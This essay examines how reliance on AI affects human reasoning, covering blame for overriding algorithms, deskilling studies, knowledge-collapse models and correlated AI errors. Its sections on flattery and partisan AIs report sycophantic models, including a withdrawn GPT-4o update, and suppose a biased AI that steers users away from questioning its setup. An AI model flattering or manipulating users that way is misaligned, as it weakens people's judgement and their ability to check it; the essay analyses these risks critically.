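Neither half of Shulman's account has much support in criminal justice. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked 2,765 Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. People blamed the judge slightly more if an algorithm had recommended probation (by about 9 per cent of the scale) or if he had ignored its recommendation of prison (by about 6 per cent) than if he had no advice. The difference between the two increases wasn't significant, and a second study with 1,423 people found no reliable effect of either kind.

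Some participants seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to do his job. In their comments, many stressed that judges should use their own judgement. The AI may therefore protect the councillor less than she expects, especially if residents think they elected her to decide what is fair.

But people with the most trust in experts put about 33 per cent more blame on the judge who ignored the algorithm than people with the least trust did. If most people came to trust an AI as they trust a good expert, blame might follow Shulman's pattern. The studies don't settle this, because they didn't test an AI that everyone knew to be more reliable than people.

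Officials' decisions may also depend on how much blame they expect, even if the public would blame them more than they think. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50 per cent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected some of the blame for mistakes to fall on the algorithm.

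### Giving reasons for an override

The Federation of State Medical Boards (2024), which represents the bodies that license US doctors, expects doctors to be ready to explain why they followed or rejected an AI's recommendation, according to TechTarget's report on its guidance. A doctor who follows the AI without a reason may fall short of the required standard of care. One who rejects it should believe in good faith that doing so meets that standard.

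Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, gives similar practical advice in *Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out a method for recording what the AI contributed, what the clinician decided and why. Such a record could help a doctor whose decision to override the AI turned out badly, as long as she wrote it before anyone knew the outcome.

Even when doctors must give reasons both for following the AI and for overriding it, overriding probably takes more work. A doctor who agrees with the AI can include its finding among her reasons, while one who disagrees has to explain why she set it aside. Doctors must also decide, case after case, when to trust the AI. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, says that AI can put "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

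Employers can also penalise workers for overriding an AI, and some US health workers want legal protection from this. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes a bill, sponsored by a nurses' union and a labour federation, that would stop employers from punishing care workers solely because they overrode an AI's output or relied on it. The town could adopt a similar rule for its engineer. It could also score her overrides against the traffic counter's data, so that she built up a record of her own and didn't have to defend each override separately.

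### Competition from people who use AI

Even if nobody blames the councillor or the engineer for working without AI, competitors who use it may do the work better or more cheaply. In a JAMA essay from August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that this could happen in medicine. Medical Economics reports their claim that when AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two working together. According to the Advisory Board (2026), the four expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some medical tasks, perhaps many, by 2030. Two of them are a venture capitalist and the chief executive of a health company, so they may benefit if people believe them. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians say that AI should stay in a supportive role.

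If the essay is right, a hospital that kept doctors involved in those tasks would pay more for worse results. Patients and insurers could then switch to other hospitals, even if every doctor at the first hospital wanted to keep reasoning for herself.

This can reduce the amount of unaided reasoning without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of a region's traffic studies come from firms that use AI and half from firms that refuse to. If the first group's work grows 10 per cent a year faster than the second's, after ten years councils will be giving the firms that refuse only about 28 per cent of the work, even if none of those firms has started using AI.

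The pressure is weaker on questions like fairness, where customers can't see which answer was better. It is also weaker for councils, which don't go bankrupt when a neighbouring council reasons better. But councils do have to balance their budgets, and if the AI's advice on fairness costs almost nothing and a report by a human ethicist costs £20,000, most will choose the AI's.

The law can limit this competition by requiring that a person make certain decisions. Firms would then have to keep paying someone to decide, although the rule couldn't stop that person from accepting every answer the AI gave. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) set up a group to draft recommendations on regulating medical AI, particularly tools that work with little or no supervision by a doctor. Regulators' decisions about these tools could matter more for the practice of reasoning than any individual doctor's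 choices.

### Choosing an AI that agrees

The pressures described so far push people towards one AI that everybody trusts. But the councillor could also avoid the AI's verdict by switching to one that calls the charge unfair. Shulman isn't sure how many people would want this. He points out that there is little demand for a service that openly promises to lie to its customers. Even the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* took its name from the Russian word for truth. He thinks most people would prefer an honest AI, other things being equal, if they could easily tell which one was honest.

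But people often choose news that supports their side, because it feels good to hear that they are right. Shulman expects them to accept a biased AI if they have a respectable excuse for using it. For example, someone might be certain that her religious or ethical views are correct, notice that "honest" AI tends to weaken people's commitment to them, and ask her own AI to help her keep her views. The AI could then steer her away from thinking about how it had been set up.

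Shulman also expects AI to make biased material much easier to produce. Few scientists will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, so supporters of that view have trouble finding qualified spokespeople. AI could keep writing polished arguments for it. Wiblin is more hopeful, because most people he knows would be disturbed by the idea of cutting themselves off from contrary information. Shulman shares some of this hope, noting that many readers of *The New York Times* want their views flattered but also want accurate reporting.

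Governments could make the choice for their citizens. Shulman imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AIs weaken their users' faith and others strengthen it, and favouring the second kind. The clerics would use these AIs too, so they and their successors might become more extreme than they intended.

Shulman notes that the makers of a biased AI would have to let it reason differently about sensitive subjects than about whether a tap will work. This suggests that bias would persist mainly on questions whose answers can't be checked. If the councillor's preferred AI got the bridge traffic wrong, she would notice and might switch to another. But its bias could lead it to agree with her about fairness for years without her noticing, and its good traffic forecasts would lead her to give that agreement more weight than it deserved.

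### Flattery

An AI can confirm people's beliefs even if nobody designed it for a political party. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

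Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments, 1,604 participants rated flattering answers as better, had more trust in the AI that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right in a personal dispute and less willing to repair the relationship.

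These were personal disputes, and people may be more careful when they ask about public policy. The participants also weren't choosing between products they knew to be honest or flattering. But the results fit Shulman's guess that people like being agreed with as long as they don't recognise it as flattery. After the GPT-4o update, many users recognised the flattery and complained.

When an AI agrees with people, they can also become less likely to check it. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may examine an AI's output less carefully when it confirms what they already suspect. An AI that always agrees with the councillor gives her no evidence that she is right. If she doesn't know that it always agrees, she will become more confident and have less reason to keep thinking.

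### How the choice of an AI could become permanent

Suppose each of the town's two parties recommends its own AI. At first, people compare the two on questions that are settled quickly, and the makers of the worse one improve its forecasts to keep its users. The two AIs keep giving opposite answers about fairness. Each also gets better at explaining to its users why they shouldn't trust the other, or a third AI with a better record than either.

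The parties then compete for residents who haven't chosen an AI yet, because those residents are much easier to win over than the other side's loyal users. Once nearly everyone has chosen, most people hear good arguments against their own side only from an AI that is trying to refute them. If people also let their AIs bargain and vote for them, the views they hold at that point could shape the town's decisions long after they would otherwise have changed their minds.

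This depends on people using only one AI and finding it hard to leave. Someone who can ask both parties' AIs the same question in a minute will at least see that they disagree. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of one persuasive conversation disappeared within months, so each AI would probably have to keep persuading its users, which it could do if they used it every day.

### Why disagreement is a poor measure of independent thought

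If everyone trusted the same AI, people would disagree less, but some of that disagreement isn't worth keeping. Shulman gives the example of a claim that is 70 per cent likely to be true, which people treat as certain if it suits them and as false if it doesn't. If an AI that both sides trusted moved everyone to 70 per cent, there would be fewer differing opinions, but the ones that disappeared would mostly have come from wishful thinking.

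Two partisan AIs would preserve disagreement, but not necessarily any reasoning. The table shows how often two randomly chosen residents would disagree about the charge in four versions of a large town.

| How residents form their views | Chance that two residents disagree |
|---|---|
| Everyone accepts one AI's answer | 0% |
| Half accept one party's AI and half accept the other's | 50% |
| Everyone reasons independently about a hard question, and they split 60–40 | 48% |
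| Everyone reasons independently about an easy question and agrees | 0% |

Counting opinions can't show whether people formed them for themselves. By that measure, the town with two partisan AIs looks slightly more diverse than the one where everyone thinks about a hard question, and the town with one AI looks the same as the one where everyone works out an easy answer. Counting also overstates how much evidence the opinions provide, since 40,000 residents who repeat the answers of two AIs give the council at most two independent opinions.

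A better measure is how much people who use the same AI disagree with one another. In the town with two partisan AIs, users of the same AI never disagree. Researchers could also check whether users change their minds after their AI is updated. If one party's AI started calling the charge fair, and most of its users came to agree within a few days without hearing any new facts about the charge, their earlier opposition probably hadn't come from their own reasoning.

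## Effects on skill and shared knowledge when people reason less

The town's traffic engineer could accept all of the AI's forecasts for ten years and leave the town better informed than if she had made her own. The harm might appear only when the AI made a serious mistake and she no longer knew enough to notice. Researchers can test for this loss of skill by giving people an AI and then taking it away.

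### People who lose their chatbot

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in high-school mathematics. According to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better during practice but worse afterwards, when they had to work alone. A version of the tutor with guardrails to promote learning largely avoided this harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously that the guardrails partly reduced the harm.

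Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in adults. In their second experiment, people solved three easy fraction problems alone and then 11 more, for which about half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three final problems alone. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had access to the AI, whether or not they used it, solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who never had access.

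Liu and colleagues' first experiment found a much larger gap, 57 per cent against 74 per cent, but partly because of how they excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers, so this removed about 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it. More of the weakest people therefore stayed in the AI group.

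The second experiment also asked people with the AI how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| No access to AI | – | 77% |

People chose how to use the AI, so these results can't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. Neither group in the last two rows had any help from AI, yet the people who turned it down scored 12 points higher than those who never had the choice. Those who turned it down were probably more diligent or more confident to begin with, although the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start.

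The experiment also can't show that the AI damaged anyone's ability. People without it had practised on 11 problems, while many people with it had mostly copied its answers, so those who copied may just have missed the practice. Liu and colleagues suspect that people also become less persistent because they get used to immediate answers. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, compared with 11 per cent for the other group. In the second, the difference (10 per cent against 7) could easily be due to chance. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so it is hard to say how ten years of using AI would affect an engineer.

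The same technology can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those given mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those given no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI designed to discuss strategy without giving answers can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning.

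### Doctors after three months with AI

Reasoning less can keep a student from learning fractions, and it can also make an experienced professional lose a skill she already has. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a study of this kind of loss by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, comparing those from the three months before their centres introduced an AI detection system with those from the three months after.

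Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After they started, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 184. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so even if the fall is real, it could be small.

Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so other changes could explain the fall. For example, if the centres tended to use the AI for higher-risk patients, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The season or the mix of patients could also have changed. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between the two periods, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or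 had just got used to a screen that showed them where to look, a habit that might disappear after a few weeks without the AI.

### Go players who got better

The best evidence that a superhuman AI can make people better at reasoning comes from the board game Go. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has ever been rated above 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts who will win. The program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the standard Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would have less than a 1 in 1,600 chance of beating it.

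*Computers and chess masters* summarises studies of what happened next. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of Go players' moves had been fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program of this kind came out. Quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players gaining most. Shin and colleagues found that players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers did. The soldiers may also have had less time for Go, but the comparison makes it more likely that AI caused the improvement.

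In a 2023 paper, Shin and colleagues found that Go players' moves had also become more novel, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions. A move that is new to human Go can still come from a machine, so this novelty doesn't show that players were thinking more independently. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, in a replay of 300 years of human matches, people's choices had moved steeply towards a Go program's since 2017. So Go players probably became both more skilled and more alike.

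### Why AI weakens some skills and strengthens others

Go players study with the AI but compete without it. They have a strong reason to work out why a move is good, because an opponent will soon play something that the AI never showed them. The people doing fractions had no such reason, since they didn't know that the AI would be taken away. The Polish doctors had the AI beside them while they worked and expected to keep using it.

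Go players also find out when they are wrong. A player who has memorised the AI's openings without understanding them will start losing, and can go back to find out why. The town's engineer would get similar practice if she recorded her own forecasts before seeing the AI's and later studied the cases where the AI did better. Gajos and Mamykina's experiment with nutrition decisions is consistent with this, since people learned only when they saw the AI's explanation and had to reach the decision themselves.

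This arrangement would be much harder to copy for the question about the charge. The councillor could still reason first and read the AI's arguments afterwards, but no outcome like a lost game would show her that she had reasoned badly. If her view moved towards the AI's each year, she could be learning about fairness or only about the AI's answers.

### When sound beliefs stop paying

People also need a reason to keep a skill. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden argues that delegating to AI could weaken both the incentive and the selection for people to have reasonable beliefs. For example, a treasurer who expects to lose her job if she misjudges tax receipts has an incentive to learn about tax. Selection works even if nobody tries to improve, because people with bad judgement tend to lose money, elections and jobs to people with better judgement.

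Suppose half of a region's business owners have good judgement and a 5 per cent chance of going bankrupt each year, and the other half have poor judgement and a 15 per cent chance. After ten years, about 75 per cent of the surviving owners will have good judgement, although none of them has learned anything. If AI makes the decisions for all of them and brings everyone's risk down to 5 per cent, the share will still be 50 per cent. More businesses will have survived, which is good, but the region will have lost a process that put people with good judgement in charge.

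Finnveden ties this to a future in which AIs make all the decisions that matter for people's power. An oracle leaves the decisions to people, so business owners who ignored it or asked it the wrong questions would still suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Over time, selection might then favour people who consult an AI well over people who understand a business well. He also sees a benefit in delegation, which could give people who can't afford good advisers the same quality of judgement as those who can.

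On questions such as fairness, selection for correct views was probably already weak. Councillors lose their seats for being unpopular, and unpopularity is a poor sign that they were wrong.

### A model in which shared knowledge collapses

People also learn from each other's work, so one person's choice to rely on AI can affect what others know. The theoretical paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this might happen. When the engineer works out why cars queue on Mill Lane, she gets the answer she wanted and also learns something about queues in general. Other engineers benefit from that general knowledge, but she has no reason to consider this when she decides how hard to work. If an AI gives her the answer about Mill Lane, she will do less work, and the other engineers will learn less from her.

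The model measures knowledge by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's errors. In simplified notation, the precision of what one person knows about her own situation is

*Y* = *Y*₀ + *be* + *A*

where *Y*₀ is what she knows without trying, *e* is her effort, *b* is how much she learns from each unit of it, and *A* is the precision of the AI's advice. The precision of the general knowledge that everyone shares, *X*, changes from one period to the next:

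1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *cNe*) + *D*

Here *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *c* is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool, and *D* is how much the world changes, which puts old knowledge out of date.

Suppose *X* is 10, people's efforts add 5 each period, and *D* is 1/30. Their efforts raise *X* to 15, and changes in the world then lower it back to 10, because 1/15 + 1/30 = 1/10. If AI halves people's effort, they add only 2.5. *X* then falls to about 8.8 in the first period and eventually settles at 7.5.

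That assumes effort stays at half its old level, but in the model it falls further. People work until a little more effort would cost them as much as it gained, which gives

*e* = [*K* · *G*(*X*) · *g*(*Y*)]ʳ

The bracketed term is the reward for a little more effort. *K* is a constant, *G*(*X*) is the chance that a person's general understanding is accurate enough to be useful, and *g*(*Y*) is how much a little more local precision improves her chance of being right about her own situation. More accurate AI raises *Y*, which lowers *g*(*Y*) and so reduces effort. *X* then shrinks, which lowers *G*(*X*) and reduces effort further. Someone who no longer understands traffic has little use for detailed facts about Mill Lane, so she has less reason to collect them.

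### How strongly effort has to respond

The exponent *r* measures how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. Whether shared knowledge, *X*, can collapse completely depends on whether *r* is above 4. Suppose *X* is already small and falls to a quarter of its value. The reward for effort halves, because it is proportional to the square root of *X* when *X* is small. The effort needed to keep *X* steady falls to a sixteenth, because it is proportional to the square of *X*, as there is less knowledge to go out of date.

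If *r* is 3, halving the reward cuts effort to an eighth. Effort then falls less than the need for it, so *X* eventually stops shrinking. If *r* is 4, effort and the need for it fall at the same rate. If *r* is 5, halving the reward cuts effort to 1/32, which is less than people need, and every further fall worsens the shortage.

This condition is demanding, because when *r* is 4, a 10 per cent cut in the reward for effort makes people work about 34 per cent less. If *r* is below 4, shared knowledge always settles at some level above zero, but more accurate AI lowers that level. If *r* is above 4, the outcome depends on how much people knew to begin with when the AI is only moderately accurate, but beyond a certain accuracy shared knowledge disappears whatever the starting point.

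In both cases, given a mild assumption about how much people know without trying, more accurate AI helps people up to a point and then harms them. The harm comes from people losing the general knowledge that made the AI's advice useful. The AI remains just as accurate about Mill Lane, because the equations hold *A* fixed.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling of human knowledge always helps. They also consider regulators who withhold the AI's advice until shared knowledge has recovered and then cap the advice's precision. If *r* is above 4 and a very large number of people pool their knowledge, the best cap is more than 80 per cent of the precision at which shared knowledge collapses. A regulator aiming for the best cap would therefore have little room for error, and nobody knows what level of precision would cause the collapse.

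### Objections to the model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that AI could reduce what people contribute to shared knowledge, but doubt that this will lead to collapse. They mainly object that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep working hard even when an AI answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about the minimum years of medical training.

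Kallel and El Louadi propose to measure the response by comparing the number of public contributions from teams that get AI assistants at different times. This would be useful, but it would measure how much effort falls when AI becomes more accurate, whereas *r* is how much effort falls when the reward for it falls. The study could therefore find a large drop in effort without showing whether *r* is above 4.

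The best evidence for the first part of the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, compared with similar sites less exposed to it. Programmers presumably began solving their problems in private chats, where the next person with the same problem couldn't find the solution. Kallel and El Louadi point out that some of the reasoning may have moved to places researchers can't see, such as companies' internal wikis, where at least colleagues can use it.

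They also object that the model's AI never adds to general knowledge, although real systems do. AlphaFold, for example, has predicted protein structures that any biologist can use. AI could also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's notes on an unusual case into a publishable report. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate both points. In one extension of their model, AI also helps people pool knowledge, but shared knowledge still disappears as the AI becomes more accurate unless pooling improves fast enough. In another, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it.

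The disagreement is therefore about whether AI contributes more to shared knowledge as it becomes more accurate. If its contribution grows fast enough, shared knowledge can increase even while people work less. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to make real discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that this is already happening in mathematics. Where checking is slow or costly, Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to recycle its own output. If they are right, the danger is smallest in fields like mathematics and greatest on questions like the charge, where human reasoning may be the only source of new ideas.

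Another objection is that the people in the model are all alike and live for only one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that overlapping generations and people with different preferences would change the results. Judging by the equations, she could be right about complete collapse. If a few enthusiasts always study traffic, whatever the reward, they add a fixed amount to the pool each period, just as AI does in the second extension, so shared knowledge can't fall to zero. Such people do seem to exist, since 12 per cent of those given free answers in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they hadn't used them. But an enthusiast's work helps other people only if they can find it and still know enough to use it.

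Kallel and El Louadi add that people have often feared this kind of loss before. Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, worried that writing would make people forgetful. They also acknowledge that AI differs from writing in an important way, because writing stored the results of people's reasoning and AI can do the reasoning itself. Their stronger point is that companies won't make their products less accurate on purpose. If the town's AI gave blurred forecasts, the council would buy a different one.

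### Why cheap copying may not help

A simpler model gives a related result without any assumptions about general and local knowledge. In 1988, Alan Rogers simulated a population whose members could learn about a changing world for themselves or copy others. Although copying took little effort, it did not make the population better off, a result that became known as *Rogers' paradox*.

Suppose many towns must time their traffic lights each year. A town that studies its own traffic gets the timing right 80 per cent of the time, but the study's cost is equivalent to 20 percentage points of accuracy, so the town's net score is 60. Copying another town's timing from last year is free. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that traffic patterns change everywhere and make all the old timings wrong.

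When almost every town studies, a town that copies is right 72 per cent of the time (90 per cent of 80), at no cost. This is better than the score of 60 from studying, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more towns copy from towns that also copied, and out-of-date timings circulate for longer. Copying stops spreading when its score falls to 60, which happens when a third of the towns still study. Every town then scores 60, as it did before any town could copy.

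*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates people who can work out the best behaviour themselves, copy another person or copy an AI that learns from the whole population at once. On average, about 58 per cent of them had the right behaviour, the same as when everyone had to work it out alone. This didn't change when copying the AI was easier or more reliable than copying another person.

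People can avoid the paradox by copying selectively. Collins and colleagues cite earlier work on "critical" learners, who switch between copying and learning for themselves depending on which they expect to work better. In the traffic-light example, suppose each town copies first, can see at no cost whether the timing works, and pays for a study only if it doesn't. In the long run, about 98 per cent of towns will have the right timing and only 12 per cent will need a study each year. The average score rises from 60 to about 95.

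All of that gain depends on seeing when a copied answer is wrong. A town can check its traffic lights by watching the queue, but a council that copies another council's verdict on fairness has no similar way to check it. The council could switch to reasoning for itself at random, or when it feels uneasy, but neither would bring much of the gain.

Collins and colleagues also extend their model to the possibility that learning from AI damages people's own ability to learn. In the traffic-light example, suppose that after years of copying, towns' engineers get the timing right in only 70 per cent of their studies. A study is then worth 50, so copying spreads until it is also worth only 50, and every town ends up worse off than before copying was possible. A town that had never copied would still score 60, but it would have had to resist copying in the early years, when its neighbours were scoring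 72.

These results apply to an AI that only repeats what people have already learned. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, so players who copied it got something new. The council's AI might likewise improve on human traffic forecasts by finding patterns in the counter's data. Its views on fairness are more likely to come from what people have written and what its raters approved of, so on fairness it is more like the AI in the model.

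### A thousand people repeating one AI

Copying also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose 1,000 councils each have a 5 per cent chance of getting a question wrong. If they reason independently, about 50 will be wrong, and each of those can compare its answer with the answers of the other 950. If they all repeat one AI with the same chance of error, the average number of mistakes is still 50, but there is a 5 per cent chance that every council is wrong and none is left to point out the mistake. Their agreement therefore shouldn't count as 1,000 independent judgements.

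A group can catch a fault that only a few of its members would notice, provided enough people check independently. If 100 engineers independently check a faulty forecast, and each has only a 5 per cent chance of spotting the fault, the chance that at least one spots it is over 99 per cent. If only five check, the chance falls to about 23 per cent.

Claims repeated from an AI can also become training data for AI systems. Marchal and colleagues warn that AI systems will write much of the information that they and other systems later learn from. For example, a news story written by one AI can become a source for the next. If the council's AI calls the charge fair, that verdict might appear in the council's minutes, then in the local paper, and then in the training data of a new model. The training data would then contain multiple sources that support the charge, all based on one answer.

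Yang and colleagues conclude from their survey of the evidence that such feedback loops are already making ideas more alike, and that they could also split people into groups with little in common. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists beliefs becoming more alike among the ways AI could weaken democratic institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite some direct evidence, an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which essays written with ChatGPT were much more similar to each other. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found that the claims in AI answers varied more with newer models than with older ones, but less than the claims in web search results.

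Variety isn't valuable for its own sake, since a web search also turns up more nonsense. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that sameness has an advantage, because AI can connect unrelated fields by putting their specialised knowledge into a standard form. An engineer might learn from an AI that hospitals have already solved her queueing problem. This could well produce more new ideas. It helps less with finding mistakes, because if every field learns about the others through the same AI, they will all receive its errors too.

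### Whether other AIs could supply the dissent

If people stop reasoning for themselves, perhaps other AI systems could provide the disagreement. The council could buy a second AI from a different company and carefully review every question on which the two gave different answers. This would cost far less than keeping 15 councillors practised at reasoning, and the second AI would be much more accurate than they are.

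How well a second AI can check the council's AI depends on how many mistakes the two share. Suppose each makes 50 mistakes on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 30 of those mistakes are the same. The table compares how well the second AI and the councillor catch the errors of the council's AI. The councillor's mistakes are independent of the AI's.

| Who checks the AI | Errors caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 right answers |
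|---|---|---|
| Second AI, right 95% of the time | 20 | 20 |
| Councillor, right 70% of the time | 35 | 285 |
| Councillor out of practice, right 55% of the time | about 28 | about 428 |

The councillor catches more errors than the second AI, despite being much less accurate, because she doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first AI. But only one in nine of her objections is right, compared with half of the second AI's. The second AI is therefore the better first check, and people are more useful for finding the 30 errors that both systems make. Adding a third and fourth AI won't help find those errors if they make them too. It already took four independent dissenters, each 70 per cent accurate, to outweigh the AI. As the councillor loses practice, she catches fewer errors and raises more false alarms, so her colleagues have more reason to ignore her.

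The figure of 30 shared errors is invented, and the real figure probably varies a lot by subject. It may often be high, because AI companies train their models on overlapping data and with similar objectives. Three leading systems all missed the error that OSVerify found in a number theory paper, and human and AI forecasters have both kept underestimating AI progress. These are only a few cases, and OSVerify's success also shows that a system built to look for errors can catch some that other systems share.

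When answers can be checked, anyone can measure two AI systems' shared errors by giving both the same questions and counting how often they give the same wrong answer. The council could do this with traffic forecasts before it paid for a second AI. It can't do this for fairness, because it can't check the answers, and two systems that agree may both be right or may both have learned from the same raters. It also can't assume that systems that make different mistakes about traffic will make different mistakes about fairness.

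Using AIs that draw on different information may matter more than buying them from different companies. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compare AIs that learn from local or specialised data with a single AI that learns from everyone. In their model, the local AIs reliably improve what people learn, and replacing them with the single AI makes people worse informed about at least one thing. Wright and colleagues also found that AI models gave more varied answers when they looked up outside documents before replying.

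The council's second AI could therefore work from the town's own records, such as bus timetables, shift patterns and complaints from the estate. The town could also interview residents about how the charge would affect them and whether they think it is fair. It would have to interview them before they asked an AI, because afterwards some might repeat the answer the council was trying to check.
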